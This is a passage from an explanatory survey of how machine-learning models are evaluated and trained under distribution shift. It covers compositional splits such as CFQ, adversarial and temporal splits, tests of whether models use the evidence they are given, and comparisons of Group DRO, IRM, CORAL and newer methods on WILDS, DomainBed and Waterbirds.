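Later models did better, though GLUE-X gives only indirect evidence because it reports the average of a model's scores on HANS and SciTail, a dataset of science questions. Among models fine-tuned on a different entailment dataset, T5-large averaged 81.5% and BERT 59.5%. T5-large must therefore have scored at least 63% on HANS, even if it made no errors on SciTail. A near-perfect score from a current model would be hard to interpret, because the HANS templates have been public since 2019 and developers may have trained on them, deliberately or not.

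### Familiar parts in new combinations

People who understand "Who directed Inception?" and know what "produce" means also understand "Who produced Inception?". In *Measuring Compositional Generalization*, Keysers, Schärli and colleagues (2019) designed a way to test whether a model can combine known parts like this. It is difficult to make the combinations in the test set new while keeping the parts familiar. If the test also contained new words, a model might fail because of those words rather than the new combinations.

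Compositional Freebase Questions (CFQ) is a dataset of 239,357 questions about films, people and companies, generated from a set of rules. The model has to translate each question into a database query. The dataset includes a record of the rules that produced each question, and this record is the auxiliary variable. Each rule is an atom, and each combination of rules is a compound.

To compare the training and test sets, Keysers and colleagues use the Chernoff coefficient. If $p_k$ is the frequency of item $k$ in the training set and $q_k$ its frequency in the test set, the coefficient and the divergence are

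$$C_\alpha(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_k p_k^{\alpha}\, q_k^{1-\alpha}, \qquad D = 1 - C_\alpha(P \,\|\, Q)$$

The divergence is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they have no items in common. Keysers and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.5 for atoms and 0.1 for compounds. With the lower value, whether a compound occurs in training matters more than how often it occurs.

A small example with two verbs and two question forms shows the effect:

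| Compound | Training set A | Training set B | Test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Who directed …?" | 50% | 45% | 0% |
| "Did … produce …?" | 50% | 45% | 0% |
| "Who produced …?" | 0% | 5% | 50% |
| "Did … direct …?" | 0% | 5% | 50% |

Each verb and each question form appears in half of the questions in all three sets, so the atom divergence is 0 for both training sets. The compound divergence is 1 for training set A. For training set B, the coefficient is $2 \times 0.05^{0.1} \times 0.5^{0.9} \approx 0.79$, so the compound divergence is only 0.21, even though a tenth of the training questions combine a verb and a question form as the test questions do. With $\alpha = 0.5$, it would be 0.68.

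In the real dataset, Keysers and colleagues search for splits that maximize compound divergence while keeping atom divergence at or below 0.02. Their algorithm adds questions to the training and test sets one at a time, choosing the question that best keeps the two divergences near their targets.

| Model | CFQ, random split | CFQ, maximum divergence | SCAN, random split | SCAN, maximum divergence |
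|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM with attention | 97.4% | 14.9% | 99.9% | 6.1% |
| Transformer | 98.5% | 17.9% | 100.0% | 1.1% |
| Universal Transformer | 98.0% | 18.9% | 99.9% | 1.2% |

SCAN is an older and simpler dataset of navigation commands such as "turn left twice and jump". The maximum-divergence splits have a compound divergence of about 0.7 on both datasets.

Harder questions cannot explain the drop on CFQ. Each test set has about 12,000 questions, or 5% of the dataset, and the Transformer got 1.5% of questions wrong under the random split. Even if it made errors at that rate across the whole dataset and they all fell in one maximum-divergence test set, it would still have answered about 70% of that set correctly.

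Keysers and colleagues also made splits with intermediate divergences and found that accuracy declined steadily as divergence rose. Compound divergence explained 81% to 88% of the variation in accuracy, whereas the difference in length between training and test examples explained only 11% to 22%. *-CFQ* (2020) reports that the relation also holds for architectures designed for compositional generalization.

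But compound divergence doesn't explain all the differences in accuracy. On the first of the three maximum-divergence splits, the models were 29% to 37% accurate. Their averages over all three splits were below 19%, so they must have averaged less than 14% on the other two, even though the compound divergences were nearly the same (0.69, 0.71 and 0.70). Evidently it matters which combinations are missing as well as how many, so a developer who used a single split could get a misleading result.

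Keysers and colleagues got the low scores from networks they trained only on these datasets. Web text probably contains many instances of "Who produced …?", so for a model pretrained on it, the divergence between CFQ's training and test sets no longer measures how new the combinations are.

### Random, length-based and adversarial splits

Most text datasets don't record the rules behind each sentence, but a designer can compute an auxiliary variable from the text itself. Researchers disagree about whether splitting the data by such a variable gives a better test than a random split. Gorman and Bedrick (2019) recommended random splits after finding that models ranked differently on a well-known dataset's standard split than on random ones. Søgaard, Ebert and colleagues (2020) replied in *We Need to Talk About Random Splits* that random splits overestimate how well models will perform on new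 data.

They compared random splits with two alternatives. The length-based split puts roughly the longest 10% of sentences in the test set. The adversarial split is meant to maximize the Wasserstein distance between the training and test sets, which is the least average distance the points of one set must move to turn it into the other. Finding the best such split is computationally infeasible, so they picked a random example and used its nearest neighbours as the test set, which makes the test set a compact cluster of similar texts.

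They also tested each model on a new sample, such as newspaper articles from a different publisher or headlines from a later year. The table gives results for six of their seven tasks. A score of 0.8 means the model makes 80% fewer errors than a simple baseline.

| Task | Random | Length-based | Adversarial | New sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling parts of speech | 0.962 | 0.960 | 0.944 | 0.927 |
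| Recognizing which word a sentence contains | 0.527 | 0.232 | 0.250 | 0.279 |
| Detecting swapped words | 0.808 | 0.695 | 0.706 | 0.450 |
| Writing headlines | 0.095 | 0.062 | 0.040 | 0.069 |
| Predicting emojis | 0.125 | 0.196 | −0.040 | 0.091 |
| Classifying news | 0.681 | 0.720 | 0.634 | 0.618 |

Random splits overestimated performance on the new sample for all seven tasks, length-based splits for five and adversarial splits for four. The mean squared difference between estimated performance and performance on the new sample was 0.030 for random splits, 0.015 for length-based splits and 0.011 for adversarial splits. The swapped-word task accounts for more than half of each figure, but the order is the same without it.

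The type of split can also change which model looks better. When Søgaard and colleagues removed one component from their part-of-speech tagger, its score fell from 0.962 to 0.952 on random splits but rose from 0.927 to 0.930 on the new sample. They recommend several independent test sets where possible, and several biased splits otherwise.

Liu and Dorr (2024), in *The Effect of Data Partitioning Strategy on Model Generalizability*, reached the opposite conclusion for a different task, dividing words into their meaningful parts ("avocados" into "avocado" and "s"). For each of 19 languages, they set aside a new sample of words and split the rest into training and evaluation sets, either randomly or adversarially. They compared four types of model. The evaluation scores closely matched the scores on the new sample when the splits were random, but were much too low when the splits were adversarial.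 Model rankings from random splits also agreed more consistently with the rankings on new samples.

The two results are compatible because the studies used different kinds of new data. Søgaard and colleagues took most of their new samples from other sources or later dates. Liu and Dorr drew theirs from the same word lists as the training data, because they had no separate sources for these languages. When a new sample is a random part of the same list, a random split will almost certainly predict the score on it. Liu and Dorr also repeated the experiment with adversarially chosen samples, but they drew those from the same lists. A random split is therefore suitable for a developer who expects more of the same data, but not for one who expects data from another publisher or year.

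An adversarial split gives a poor estimate of expected performance, since the distance it creates between training and test data is unrelated to the distance a model will meet in use. The split can be too mild, as with swapped words, or too severe, as with emojis. The drop in performance also varies between datasets. In *Data-driven Model Generalizability in Crosslinguistic Low-resource Morphological Segmentation* (2022), adversarial splits lowered the average F1 score by 17.9 points for Zulu and 6.8 for Russian.

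Clusters can also come from a model's own internal features. *Latent Feature-based Data Splits to Improve Generalisation Evaluation* (2023) applies this method to hate speech with four language models, and its results suggest that such splits approximate worst-case performance. In its experiments, no single surface property of the text predicted how hard a split was. Such a split can expose a weakness that nobody thought to look for, but the designer may not be able to say what kind of text the model fails on.

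### Text from after the training period

A split by date is easier to interpret than a split by cluster, and it corresponds to a shift that every deployed model faces. *Mind the Gap* (2021) uses the term "temporal generalization" for a language model's ability to handle text from after its training period. It argues that language data form a time series, so evaluators should train a model on earlier text and test it on later text. A random split mixes the periods, so a model may train on articles from the same week as the test articles.

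Yuan and colleagues make a similar recommendation for a different reason. Large models train on so much public text that almost any older dataset might be in it. Yuan and colleagues are therefore certain of a shift only in text published after the training data was collected.

The drops can be modest over short periods. In experiments by Søgaard and colleagues, the news classification score fell from 0.681 on random splits to 0.618 on headlines from the following year, and the emoji score fell from 0.125 to 0.091 on tweets from the day after the training data.

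As with the wheat fields, a lower score on later questions may only mean that they are harder. An evaluator can check this with two models whose training data end at different dates. Suppose they score as follows:

| | Questions from 2022 | Questions from 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Model with data up to 2023 | 80% | 65% |
| Model with data up to 2025 | 85% | 80% |

Both sets of questions fall within the newer model's training period, and it scores 5 points lower on the later set. If the later questions are harder by the same amount for both models, the cut-off accounts for 10 of the 15 points the older model loses.

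Those 10 points can still have several causes. The older model may lack facts that did not exist when its training ended, it may be worse at handling new topics and expressions, or it may have memorized answers to the 2022 questions. A model's training data cannot include the winner of an election held after training ended, so a wrong answer to such a question doesn't measure the model's skill. Questions about a new article test skill better if the evaluator includes the article in the prompt, because the model then has the facts it needs.

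Time-based tests also expire. Once developers collect newer training data, last year's questions no longer fall after the training period, so evaluators must keep writing new ones and report each model's cut-off date along with its score.

### Testing whether a model uses the evidence

Many text benchmarks give a model a question or claim together with some evidence, such as a passage from an encyclopedia. If metadata alone, such as the type of question, are enough to predict the labels, one might conclude that models ignore the evidence. Shao (2026), in *Metadata Predictability Is Not Evidence Dependence*, argues that this does not follow, and proposes measuring the two properties separately:

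$$\text{MPDS} = \frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{meta}}}{\text{Acc}_{\text{full}}}, \qquad \Delta\text{Evi} = \text{Acc}_{\text{full}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{shuf}}$$

Here $\text{Acc}_{\text{meta}}$ is the accuracy of a predictor that sees only metadata and gives the most common label for each value. $\text{Acc}_{\text{full}}$ is the accuracy of the full system. $\text{Acc}_{\text{shuf}}$ is the full system's accuracy after the evaluator randomly shuffles the evidence among examples, leaving every question and label in place. A system that ignores the evidence will do equally well after the shuffle, so its $\Delta\text{Evi}$ will be about 0.

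Suppose that in a fact-checking dataset 80% of claims about films are true and 80% of claims about politicians are false. A predictor given only the topic is 80% accurate. One model uses the evidence and scores 96%, but only 50% after the evidence is exchanged. A second model relies on the topic and scores 80% both times. The MPDS is high for both (0.83 and 1), but $\Delta\text{Evi}$ is 0.46 for the first and 0 for the second, so only the intervention on the evidence shows directly which model uses it.

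Shao applied the intervention to three existing datasets, using a simple classifier based on word frequencies and several small transformers, including BERT.

| Dataset | $\Delta\text{Evi}$, word-frequency classifier | $\Delta\text{Evi}$, BERT |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI (pairs of sentences) | −0.01 | 0.37 |
| FEVER (claims with evidence) | 0.13 | 0.68 |
| HotpotQA (questions with passages, relabelled by a rule) | About 0 | About 0 |

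The SNLI results show why testing a single weak model is not enough. BERT's accuracy fell by 37 points when the premises changed, but the word-frequency classifier made no use of the premise. An evaluator who tested only that classifier would have wrongly concluded that the labels don't depend on the premise. In an ablation, another transformer reached about 60% accuracy from the hypothesis alone, so SNLI has a shortcut, but models can still improve their accuracy by using the premise.

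The HotpotQA result is harder to interpret. Of the 600 test examples, 578 have the same label, so a system that always gives that label is 96% accurate regardless of the evidence it receives. Testing whether the evidence matters would require a balanced test set.

Screening by metadata can also make the opposite error and miss a system that does not use the evidence, because metadata predict the labels only moderately well. Shao constructed a synthetic version of HotpotQA with this pattern, with an MPDS of 0.64 and a $\Delta\text{Evi}$ of 0, but found no natural benchmark that has it, so the example does not show that the error is common.

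A positive $\Delta\text{Evi}$ does not show that a model reasons well. Shao acknowledges that the test measures sensitivity to which evidence is present, not the quality of the reasoning. After the exchange, one FEVER model gave no verdict on at least 1,980 of 2,000 claims, presumably because the evidence was about something else. A model could detect this just by checking whether the claim and the evidence share words. The models that failed on HANS would probably pass the exchange test in the same way, because random premises rarely contain all the words of the hypothesis. A stricter test would replace the evidence with a passage that has nearly the same words but the opposite meaning.

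Deleting the group of examples in which metadata best predict the labels may not remove a shortcut. When Shao did this on the synthetic HotpotQA, the ID–OOD gap grew. The rule that produced the labels contained the shortcut, so the remaining examples still had it. Deletion can also remove variation that a model needs, such as the few cows that are not on grass. Shao's finding is a single result on constructed data, and Shao does not report the size of the change. It is still a good reason to measure the gap again after any deletion and to correct the labelling rule where possible.

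## Do training methods that are given the auxiliary variable do better?

An auxiliary variable can help to train a model as well as to test it. If the training set records the background behind each bird, a training method can use this information to make the model rely less on backgrounds, and the trained model still needs only the photograph to make a prediction. Madras and Zemel compared ERM with eight other training methods on NOOCh and Waterbirds. Four of them use environments, and the other four use only the labels or the model's own errors.

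### What each method minimizes

The simplest methods change how much each example counts. Let $w_i$ be the share of training examples that have the same label as example $i$. Reweighting multiplies the loss on example $i$ by $(1/w_i)^\alpha$, and undersampling draws the example with a probability proportional to the same quantity. Setting $\alpha = 0$ gives ERM, and $\alpha = 1$ gives every label the same total weight. In the environment versions, $w_i$ is the share of training examples in the same environment as example $i$.

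On Waterbirds with $\alpha = 1$, reweighting by label gives water birds and land birds equal total weight, but 95% of each are still on the matching background, so the background predicts the label as well as before. Reweighting by environment gives the four combinations of bird and background equal total weight. Each water bird on land then counts about 62 times as much as each land bird on land, and the background predicts the label correctly only half the time.

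Group distributionally robust optimization (Group DRO) concentrates on the environment where the model is currently doing worst. If $\ell_c(f)$ is the average loss in environment $c$, which has $n_c$ examples, it minimizes

$$L_{\text{GDRO}}(f) = \max_c \left\{ \ell_c(f) + \frac{K}{\sqrt{n_c}} \right\}$$

The second term, with an adjustable constant $K$, makes training focus more on small environments. Sagawa and colleagues found that the maximum alone is not enough for large networks. These networks fit even the worst group's training examples almost perfectly, which leaves the method little to improve. When the researchers penalized large weights more strongly or stopped training early, worst-group accuracy under group DRO rose by 10 to 40 percentage points on their three tasks.

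Invariant risk minimization (IRM) turns its search for stable features into a penalty. It multiplies the model's output by a constant $w$ and penalizes the model if changing $w$ from 1 would lower the loss in any environment:

$$L_{\text{IRM}}(f) = \sum_c \Big( \ell_c(f) + \lambda \, \big\lVert \nabla_w\, \ell_c(w f)\big|_{w=1} \big\rVert \Big)$$

In the coloured digits from process A, colour matches the label in 80% of examples in one environment and 90% in the other. A model that relies on colour with 85% confidence is overconfident in the first environment and underconfident in the second. If its output is expressed as log-odds, the gradients in the two environments are about 0.09 and −0.09, so its penalty is positive. Shape matches the label 75% of the time in both environments, so a model that relies on shape with 75% confidence has zero penalty.

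CORAL, which was not in this comparison but appears in later ones, penalizes differences between environments in the means and covariances of the network's internal features. This suits environments with similar mixes of labels, as different hospitals might have, but would make little sense for Madras and Zemel's environments, which are combinations of the label and its strongest context cue, such as cows with grass. Each environment has only one label, so making the features alike across environments would remove the information needed to predict the label.

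The same design undermines the idea behind IRM, since the best classifier for an environment that contains only cows always predicts "cow". If IRM helps in this setting, it is probably because its objective also sums the environments' average losses, which gives each environment equal weight, as reweighting by environment does with $\alpha = 1$.

The remaining two methods look for difficult examples without using environments. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) averages the loss over only the worst share of the examples, for instance the worst 10%. Focal loss keeps all the examples but reduces the influence of the easy ones. If $q_i$ is the probability that the model gives the correct label of example $i$, it minimizes

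$$L_{\text{focal}}(f) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (1-q_i)^\gamma \log q_i$$

With $\gamma = 2$, an example with $q_i = 0.9$ keeps 1% of its usual loss and one with $q_i = 0.1$ keeps 81%. Both methods can pick out water birds on land without a record of the background, provided the model predicts those birds poorly, but they also pick out blurred and mislabelled pictures.

### Results on NOOCh and Waterbirds

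All the models were ResNet-50 networks pretrained on ImageNet. The table shows AUC on hard examples, averaged over the twelve tasks for NOOCh.

| Method | Uses environments | NOOCh, co-occurrence | NOOCh, gist | Waterbirds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | No | 0.865 | 0.826 | 0.691 |
| CVaR | No | 0.873 | 0.837 | 0.703 |
| Focal loss | No | 0.857 | 0.815 | 0.506 |
| Reweighting by label | No | 0.870 | 0.830 | 0.657 |
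| Undersampling by label | No | 0.869 | 0.832 | 0.701 |
| Reweighting by environment | Yes | 0.905 | 0.849 | 0.744 |
| Undersampling by environment | Yes | 0.888 | 0.847 | 0.778 |
| IRM | Yes | 0.899 | 0.844 | 0.788 |
| Group DRO | Yes | 0.911 | 0.849 | 0.929 |

On average, every method that uses environments did better than every method that does not, but the size of the advantage varies greatly. Group DRO leads CVaR, the best method without environments, by 0.226 on Waterbirds, 0.038 under the co-occurrence criterion and 0.012 under the gist criterion.

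Madras and Zemel attribute this to how closely the environments match the criterion that defines the hard examples. The match is exact on Waterbirds, because the environments record the label and background that determine whether a bird is a hard example. The co-occurrence criterion uses all context cues and their areas, while the environments record only the strongest cue. The gist criterion depends on captions, which the environments reflect only loosely. They therefore suspect that Waterbirds makes such methods look better than they are.

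The pattern is the same when the advantage is measured as a share of the distance between CVaR's AUC and a perfect score, so greater room for improvement on Waterbirds does not alone explain it. Group DRO closes 76% of that distance on Waterbirds, 30% under the co-occurrence criterion and 7% under the gist criterion. The small advantage under the gist criterion comes mostly from two tasks, cars and sports balls, and the average over the other ten is about 0.001.

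The explanation is plausible, but the three benchmarks also differ in their images, their tasks and the strength of their spurious correlations. A direct test would keep the gist test sets and define the environments by caption similarity instead of by objects. If the explanation is right, Group DRO's advantage should grow.

On NOOCh, reweighting by environment did almost as well as Group DRO, so having the auxiliary variable mattered more than the choice of algorithm. On Waterbirds, Group DRO had a much better AUC than the other methods that use environments. But by worst-group error, IRM (12.7%) and undersampling by environment (14.6%) came close to Group DRO (10.8%), while no method without environments got below 33.6%.

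Models that did better on hard examples tended to do worse on easy ones. The two cow pictures discussed earlier are an example. Group DRO raised the predicted probability of a cow from about 0.6% to 50% for the cows on pavement, but lowered it from 74% to 25% for the cows on grass behind a giraffe. There was a similar trade-off between hard positives and hard negatives.

The methods rank differently on other metrics. ERM and undersampling had the best calibration on both hard and easy examples, and CVaR had by far the worst. Focal loss had an AUC similar to ERM's, but on hard examples its log-likelihood was close to that of the methods that use environments.

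### New domains and known groups

WILDS compares models trained with CORAL, IRM and Group DRO to models trained with ERM. The table shows results for six of the ten datasets, scored as before.

| Dataset | ERM | CORAL | IRM | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam (new cameras) | 31.0 | 32.8 | 15.1 | 23.9 |
| Camelyon17 (new hospital) | 70.3 | 59.5 | 64.2 | 68.4 |
| RxRx1 (new laboratory batches) | 29.9 | 28.4 | 8.2 | 23.0 |
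| FMoW (later years, worst region) | 32.3 | 31.7 | 30.0 | 30.8 |
| Amazon (new users) | 53.8 | 52.9 | 52.4 | 53.3 |
| CivilComments (worst group) | 56.0 | 65.6 | 66.3 | 70.0 |

Apart from CORAL's small lead on iWildCam, these methods improve on ERM only on CivilComments, the only one of the ten datasets with a pure subpopulation shift. The worst-performing group of comments occurs in training but is rare, so giving it more weight helps directly. On Camelyon17, Group DRO concentrates on whichever training hospital has the highest loss, but that hospital may have little in common with the test hospital. CORAL and IRM also improve on ERM on CivilComments, but their implementations drew more examples from the rare groups too, so these gains don't show that invariant features help.

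*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compares domain generalization methods more systematically. Earlier papers had often used different networks, data and tuning for each method, which made their results hard to compare. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built DomainBed, a testbed of seven image datasets, each divided into domains such as photographs, cartoons and sketches. They held out each domain in turn, trained on the rest with nine methods, and tried 20 random choices of settings per method. They repeated the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in total.

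Choosing the settings is itself a problem when the test domain is unknown, so Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tried three ways of doing it:

- Training-domain validation: choose the model with the best accuracy on held-out examples from the training domains.
- Leave-one-domain-out: hold out each training domain in turn and choose the settings with the best average accuracy on the domain left out.
- Oracle: choose the model with the best accuracy on held-out examples from the test domain. They do not consider this a valid way to benchmark a method.

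The table shows average OOD accuracy over the seven datasets. MMD, the best method in two of the rows, matches feature distributions across domains, as CORAL does.

| How the model was chosen | ERM | Group DRO | IRM | CORAL | Best of the nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training-domain validation | 67.0 | 65.5 | 66.0 | 67.2 | 67.2 (CORAL) |
| Leave-one-domain-out | 63.8 | 61.8 | 62.9 | 63.9 | 64.7 (MMD) |
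| Oracle | 68.9 | 68.4 | 69.2 | 69.1 | 69.4 (MMD) |

No method beat ERM's average by more than one point. The study's ERM models also scored higher than the best published results on four standard datasets, for example 67.5% against 65.5% on Office-Home, a set of pictures of everyday objects. The researchers attribute this to a larger network, varied distortions of the training images and careful tuning. Some of the earlier methods might also improve with these techniques, so the result does not refute them.

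IRM's lead over ERM in the last row comes entirely from one dataset of coloured digits, where IRM scored 70.2% and ERM 58.5%. On the other six datasets, IRM averaged 69.0% and ERM 70.7%. With training-domain validation, IRM had no advantage even on the coloured digits (51.8% against 52.0%). Validation digits from the training domains have the same link between colour and label as the training digits, so validating on them favours models that rely on colour.

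A broader comparison for subpopulation shift comes from Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*. Their benchmark, SubpopBench, covers 20 methods on 12 datasets of images, text and medical records, with more than 10,000 trained models. Besides spurious correlations, they distinguish three basic shifts, where an "attribute" is any auxiliary variable:

- Class imbalance: some labels are rare in training.
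- Attribute imbalance: some values of an attribute are rare in training, whatever the label.
- Attribute generalization: some values never occur in training.

One experiment treated a network as two parts, the layers that compute features and the final classifier that turns features into a label, and rebalanced the training examples for one part at a time. The table shows the percentage-point change in worst-group accuracy compared with ERM.

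| Part rebalanced | Spurious correlation | Class imbalance | Attribute imbalance | Attribute generalization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Features | −0.3 | −0.2 | +1.1 | −0.4 |
| Classifier | +8.1 | +11.9 | 0.0 | −0.4 |

Under a spurious correlation, ERM seems to learn usable features of both the bird and the background, and to go wrong mainly in how the classifier combines them. When an attribute value never occurs in training, there are no examples of it to rebalance. This agrees with the results on WILDS, where reweighting helped with known groups but not with new hospitals or cameras.

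Yang and colleagues slightly overstate their results when they conclude that current methods have made no progress on attribute generalization. On Living17, the set of animals from BREEDS, worst-group accuracy was 27.7% for ERM and 33.1% for a method that retrains the classifier with weights for each class. But the same method gained only 0.7 points on a dataset with altered backgrounds and lost 1.7 on NICO++.

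They also warn against relying on worst-group accuracy alone. On some datasets, models with higher worst-group accuracy had lower precision on their worst class. In medical diagnosis, for example, a model that finds more of the sick patients in a neglected group may also diagnose more healthy people as sick.

### How tuning lets the auxiliary variable in

The distinction between methods with and without the auxiliary variable is less clear than it appears in the tables. ERM doesn't use environments in its loss, but a developer still has to choose the learning rate, the penalty on large weights and when to stop training. If the developer makes these choices using validation data with a shift defined by the auxiliary variable, that variable also influences the ERM model.

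Suppose one ERM model is 97% accurate on average and 60% accurate on its worst group, and another, trained for a shorter time, is 95% accurate on average and 75% accurate on its worst group. A developer who sees only average validation accuracy would choose the first. Knowing the groups would let the developer choose the second without changing the training objective.

How a method's settings are chosen can affect accuracy more than which method is used. In DomainBed, ERM's accuracy on photographs from new camera traps was 47.2% with training-domain validation and 52.7% with oracle selection. The best method under training-domain validation scored 49.3%. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz therefore argue that a method for domain generalization is incomplete unless it specifies how to choose its settings.

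Most of the comparisons above use shifted data for tuning. The WILDS team used separate shifted validation sets for every method, including ERM, and acknowledged that this is a mild use of metadata. Madras and Zemel chose the settings that minimized the larger of the validation losses on hard positives and hard negatives. Their results for CVaR and focal loss therefore also depended on knowing which validation examples were hard.

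Developers who lack such information can do fairly well with the labels alone. Yang and colleagues compared several rules for deciding when to stop training against an oracle rule that uses worst-group accuracy on the test set. Averaged over six datasets, stopping at the highest overall accuracy gave a worst-group accuracy 15.0 points below the oracle's, while stopping at the highest worst-class accuracy gave one only 1.8 points below. The worst-class rule probably works because the worst group often belongs to the worst class, as blond men do in the celebrity photographs. It should fail when a model does equally well on every class but relies on the background in all of them.

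A method that never sees group labels can also get information about the auxiliary variable from the way its validation set was built. Deep feature reweighting (DFR) keeps the features of an ERM model and retrains the classifier, normally on validation data. In SubpopBench, it reached a worst-group accuracy of 89.0% on Waterbirds even without attribute labels, compared with 69.1% for ERM. But the Waterbirds validation set splits each kind of bird evenly between the two backgrounds, so if DFR used that set as usual, it retrained its classifier on data without the spurious correlation. A similar method that uses only the original training data reached 76.3%.

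### Auxiliary information as an input or as a training target

So far the auxiliary variable has only served to group the examples. A developer can also give it to the model as an extra input, or train the model to predict it. Xie, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *In-N-Out*, compared these two uses in a setting with few labelled examples, all in distribution, and many unlabelled ones from both distributions. They used three datasets:

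- CelebA: the task is to predict gender from a photograph. The auxiliary information is seven attributes, such as makeup or a beard, and the OOD images show people wearing hats.
- Cropland: the task is to tell whether a satellite image shows mostly cropland. The auxiliary information is the location and extra measurements of vegetation, and the OOD images come from two other states in the US.
- Land cover: the task is to classify the vegetation or terrain at a place from a series of satellite measurements. The auxiliary information is climate data, and the OOD places are in Africa.

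| Use of the auxiliary information | CelebA: ID | CelebA: OOD | Cropland: ID | Cropland: OOD | Land cover: ID | Land cover: OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.5% | 72.6% | 94.5% | 90.3% | 75.9% | 58.3% |
| As an input | 92.4% | 77.4% | 95.3% | 84.2% | 76.6% | 54.8% |
| As a training target | 94.0% | 77.7% | 95.1% | 91.6% | 72.5% | 61.0% |
| Both (In-N-Out) | 93.4% | 79.4% | 95.5% | 91.9% | 77.4% | 61.5% |

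Using the auxiliary information as an input improved ID accuracy on all three datasets but lowered OOD accuracy on the two satellite datasets. Using it as a prediction target improved OOD accuracy on all three. Location coordinates caused much of the drop in OOD accuracy on Cropland, because they help a model interpolate between nearby training points but are of little use in a state with no training data. When the vegetation measurements were the only extra input, OOD accuracy was 1.5 points higher than without auxiliary information.

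Xie and colleagues analyse the difference with a linear model. Let $v$ be a small set of features that can be computed from the input, and $u$ a set of factors that the input doesn't reveal. Both the label $y$ and the auxiliary information $z$ depend on them, with $\epsilon$ as random noise:

$$y = \theta_v^\top v + \theta_u^\top u + \epsilon, \qquad z = A v + C u$$

A model that receives $z$ as an input can infer $u$ and so predict $y$ better in distribution. But if $u$ varies much more in the new distribution, small errors in the weights on $z$ cause large prediction errors. A model trained to predict $z$ from the input learns to extract $v$, and then needs only a few labels to learn how $v$ relates to $y$. In this linear setting, its expected OOD error is provably never higher than that of a model without auxiliary information, however the inputs shift.

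In-N-Out uses the auxiliary information as both an input and a prediction target. First, a model that takes the auxiliary information as an input labels the unlabelled ID examples. A second model learns to predict the auxiliary information from the inputs alone, using all the unlabelled data, and then trains on the real and generated labels. The finished model makes predictions without the auxiliary information.

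The second model trains on unlabelled inputs from the shifted distribution, so these gains do not apply directly to domain generalization. In a smaller experiment on land cover, OOD accuracy was 57.7% when the unlabelled data came only from the original distribution and 59.8% when they came from both distributions. The table also does not show how much of the gain comes from the auxiliary information and how much from the additional images or measurements, which the first model was not given.

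### Metadata and pretrained vision models

FINO, the method of Gardès and colleagues, also uses metadata as a training target, but they compare it with training on the same images without metadata. FINO continues the training of DINOv3 without task labels. For each value $m$ of a metadata field, such as a region, it keeps a typical feature vector $p_m$. If $h$ is the feature vector of an image with the value $m$, and all vectors have length 1, the loss is

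$$\ell_{\text{meta}} = -\log \frac{\exp(h \cdot p_m / \tau)}{\sum_k \exp(h \cdot p_k / \tau)}$$

where $\tau$ is a constant. Minimizing this loss makes the features reveal the region. For a field that the developer considers a nuisance, such as the year, FINO reverses the gradient so that training removes the information from the features instead. A small classifier then learns the task from the finished features.

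The table extends the results reported earlier for the two WILDS datasets. All the methods use the same pretrained network.

| Method | Uses metadata | iWildCam, macro F1 | FMoW, worst-region accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training the whole network on labels | No | 43.4 | 40.5% |
| The same with CORAL | Yes | 38.5 | 45.9% |
| The same with Group DRO | Yes | 26.1 | 46.4% |
| Network left unchanged | No | 51.4 | 45.0% |
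| Further training without labels | No | 50.0 | 48.4% |
| FINO | Yes | 52.9 | 53.3% |

CORAL and Group DRO now do better than ordinary training on FMoW but much worse on iWildCam, so pretraining has not made these methods reliable. FINO improves on further training without metadata by 4.9 points on FMoW and 2.9 on iWildCam. But on iWildCam it is only 1.5 points above the unchanged network, and its results have a standard deviation of 0.8 between runs.

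FINO's larger gain on FMoW fits Madras and Zemel's explanation. There, FINO used the subregion and the year, which are closely related to the variables that define the test. On iWildCam it used the time of day, although the test uses images from new cameras. With only two datasets, this could be a coincidence.

The choice of metadata fields also matters. When Gardès and colleagues made the features encode all 13 available fields on FMoW, accuracy was 48.4%, the same as without metadata. On iWildCam, encoding all four fields gave a score of 52.7, almost the same as suppressing the time of day, so the gain there cannot depend on removing time-of-day information. They chose the fields for both datasets using shifted validation data, so tuning also used metadata.

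On FMoW, metadata was a better guide for adapting the network than the task's own labels. Guidance from metadata alone gave 53.3%, labels and metadata together 51.0%, and labels alone 48.3%. Labels identify which images belong to the same class, but not which differences between images come from the region or the year.

### High-loss validation examples in place of group labels

Other recent work tries to manage without the auxiliary variable during training. Yazdan Parast, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *HSFM*, start from an ERM model and leave its features unchanged, as DFR does. Their method repeats four steps:

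1. Find the validation examples of each class on which the model has the highest loss.
2. Retrain the classifier on the feature vectors of a small, class-balanced set of training examples.
3. Measure the retrained classifier's loss on the difficult validation examples.
4. Adjust the training feature vectors themselves in the direction that would lower this loss.

The table shows worst-group accuracy.

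| Method | Group labels | Waterbirds | CelebA | MetaShift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | None | 74.6% | 30.6% | 64.1% |
| Group DRO | Training and tuning | 91.4% | 88.9% | 66.0% |
| DFR | Retraining on validation data | 92.3% | 88.3% | 72.8% |
| HSFM | Tuning only | 93.1% | 89.2% | 77.2% |

HSFM matches or exceeds Group DRO on all three datasets, which suggests that developers don't need group labels for the training examples. But HSFM gets a lot of information from the validation set. It uses the hardest validation examples to guide its training, and the Waterbirds validation set has 133 water birds on land, more than twice as many as the training set.

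The comparison on MetaShift is even more unequal. The training images show cats on sofas and beds and dogs with benches and bikes, while the validation and test images all show cats and dogs with shelves. HSFM therefore learns from 81 labelled images in the test context, which Group DRO uses only for tuning. HSFM doesn't select difficult examples here either. Yazdan Parast and colleagues set the number of difficult examples at 64 per class, but the validation set has only 34 cats and 47 dogs, so the method uses all of them.

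The ERM baseline also varies between papers. Its worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds is 74.6% here, 69.1% in SubpopBench and 60% in Madras and Zemel's experiments, so the same new method could appear to improve on ERM by about 15 points more in one paper than in another. The comparison would be fairer if every method, including ERM, used the same validation images for both training and tuning.

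## Does accuracy on ordinary data predict accuracy under shift, and for which kinds of shift?

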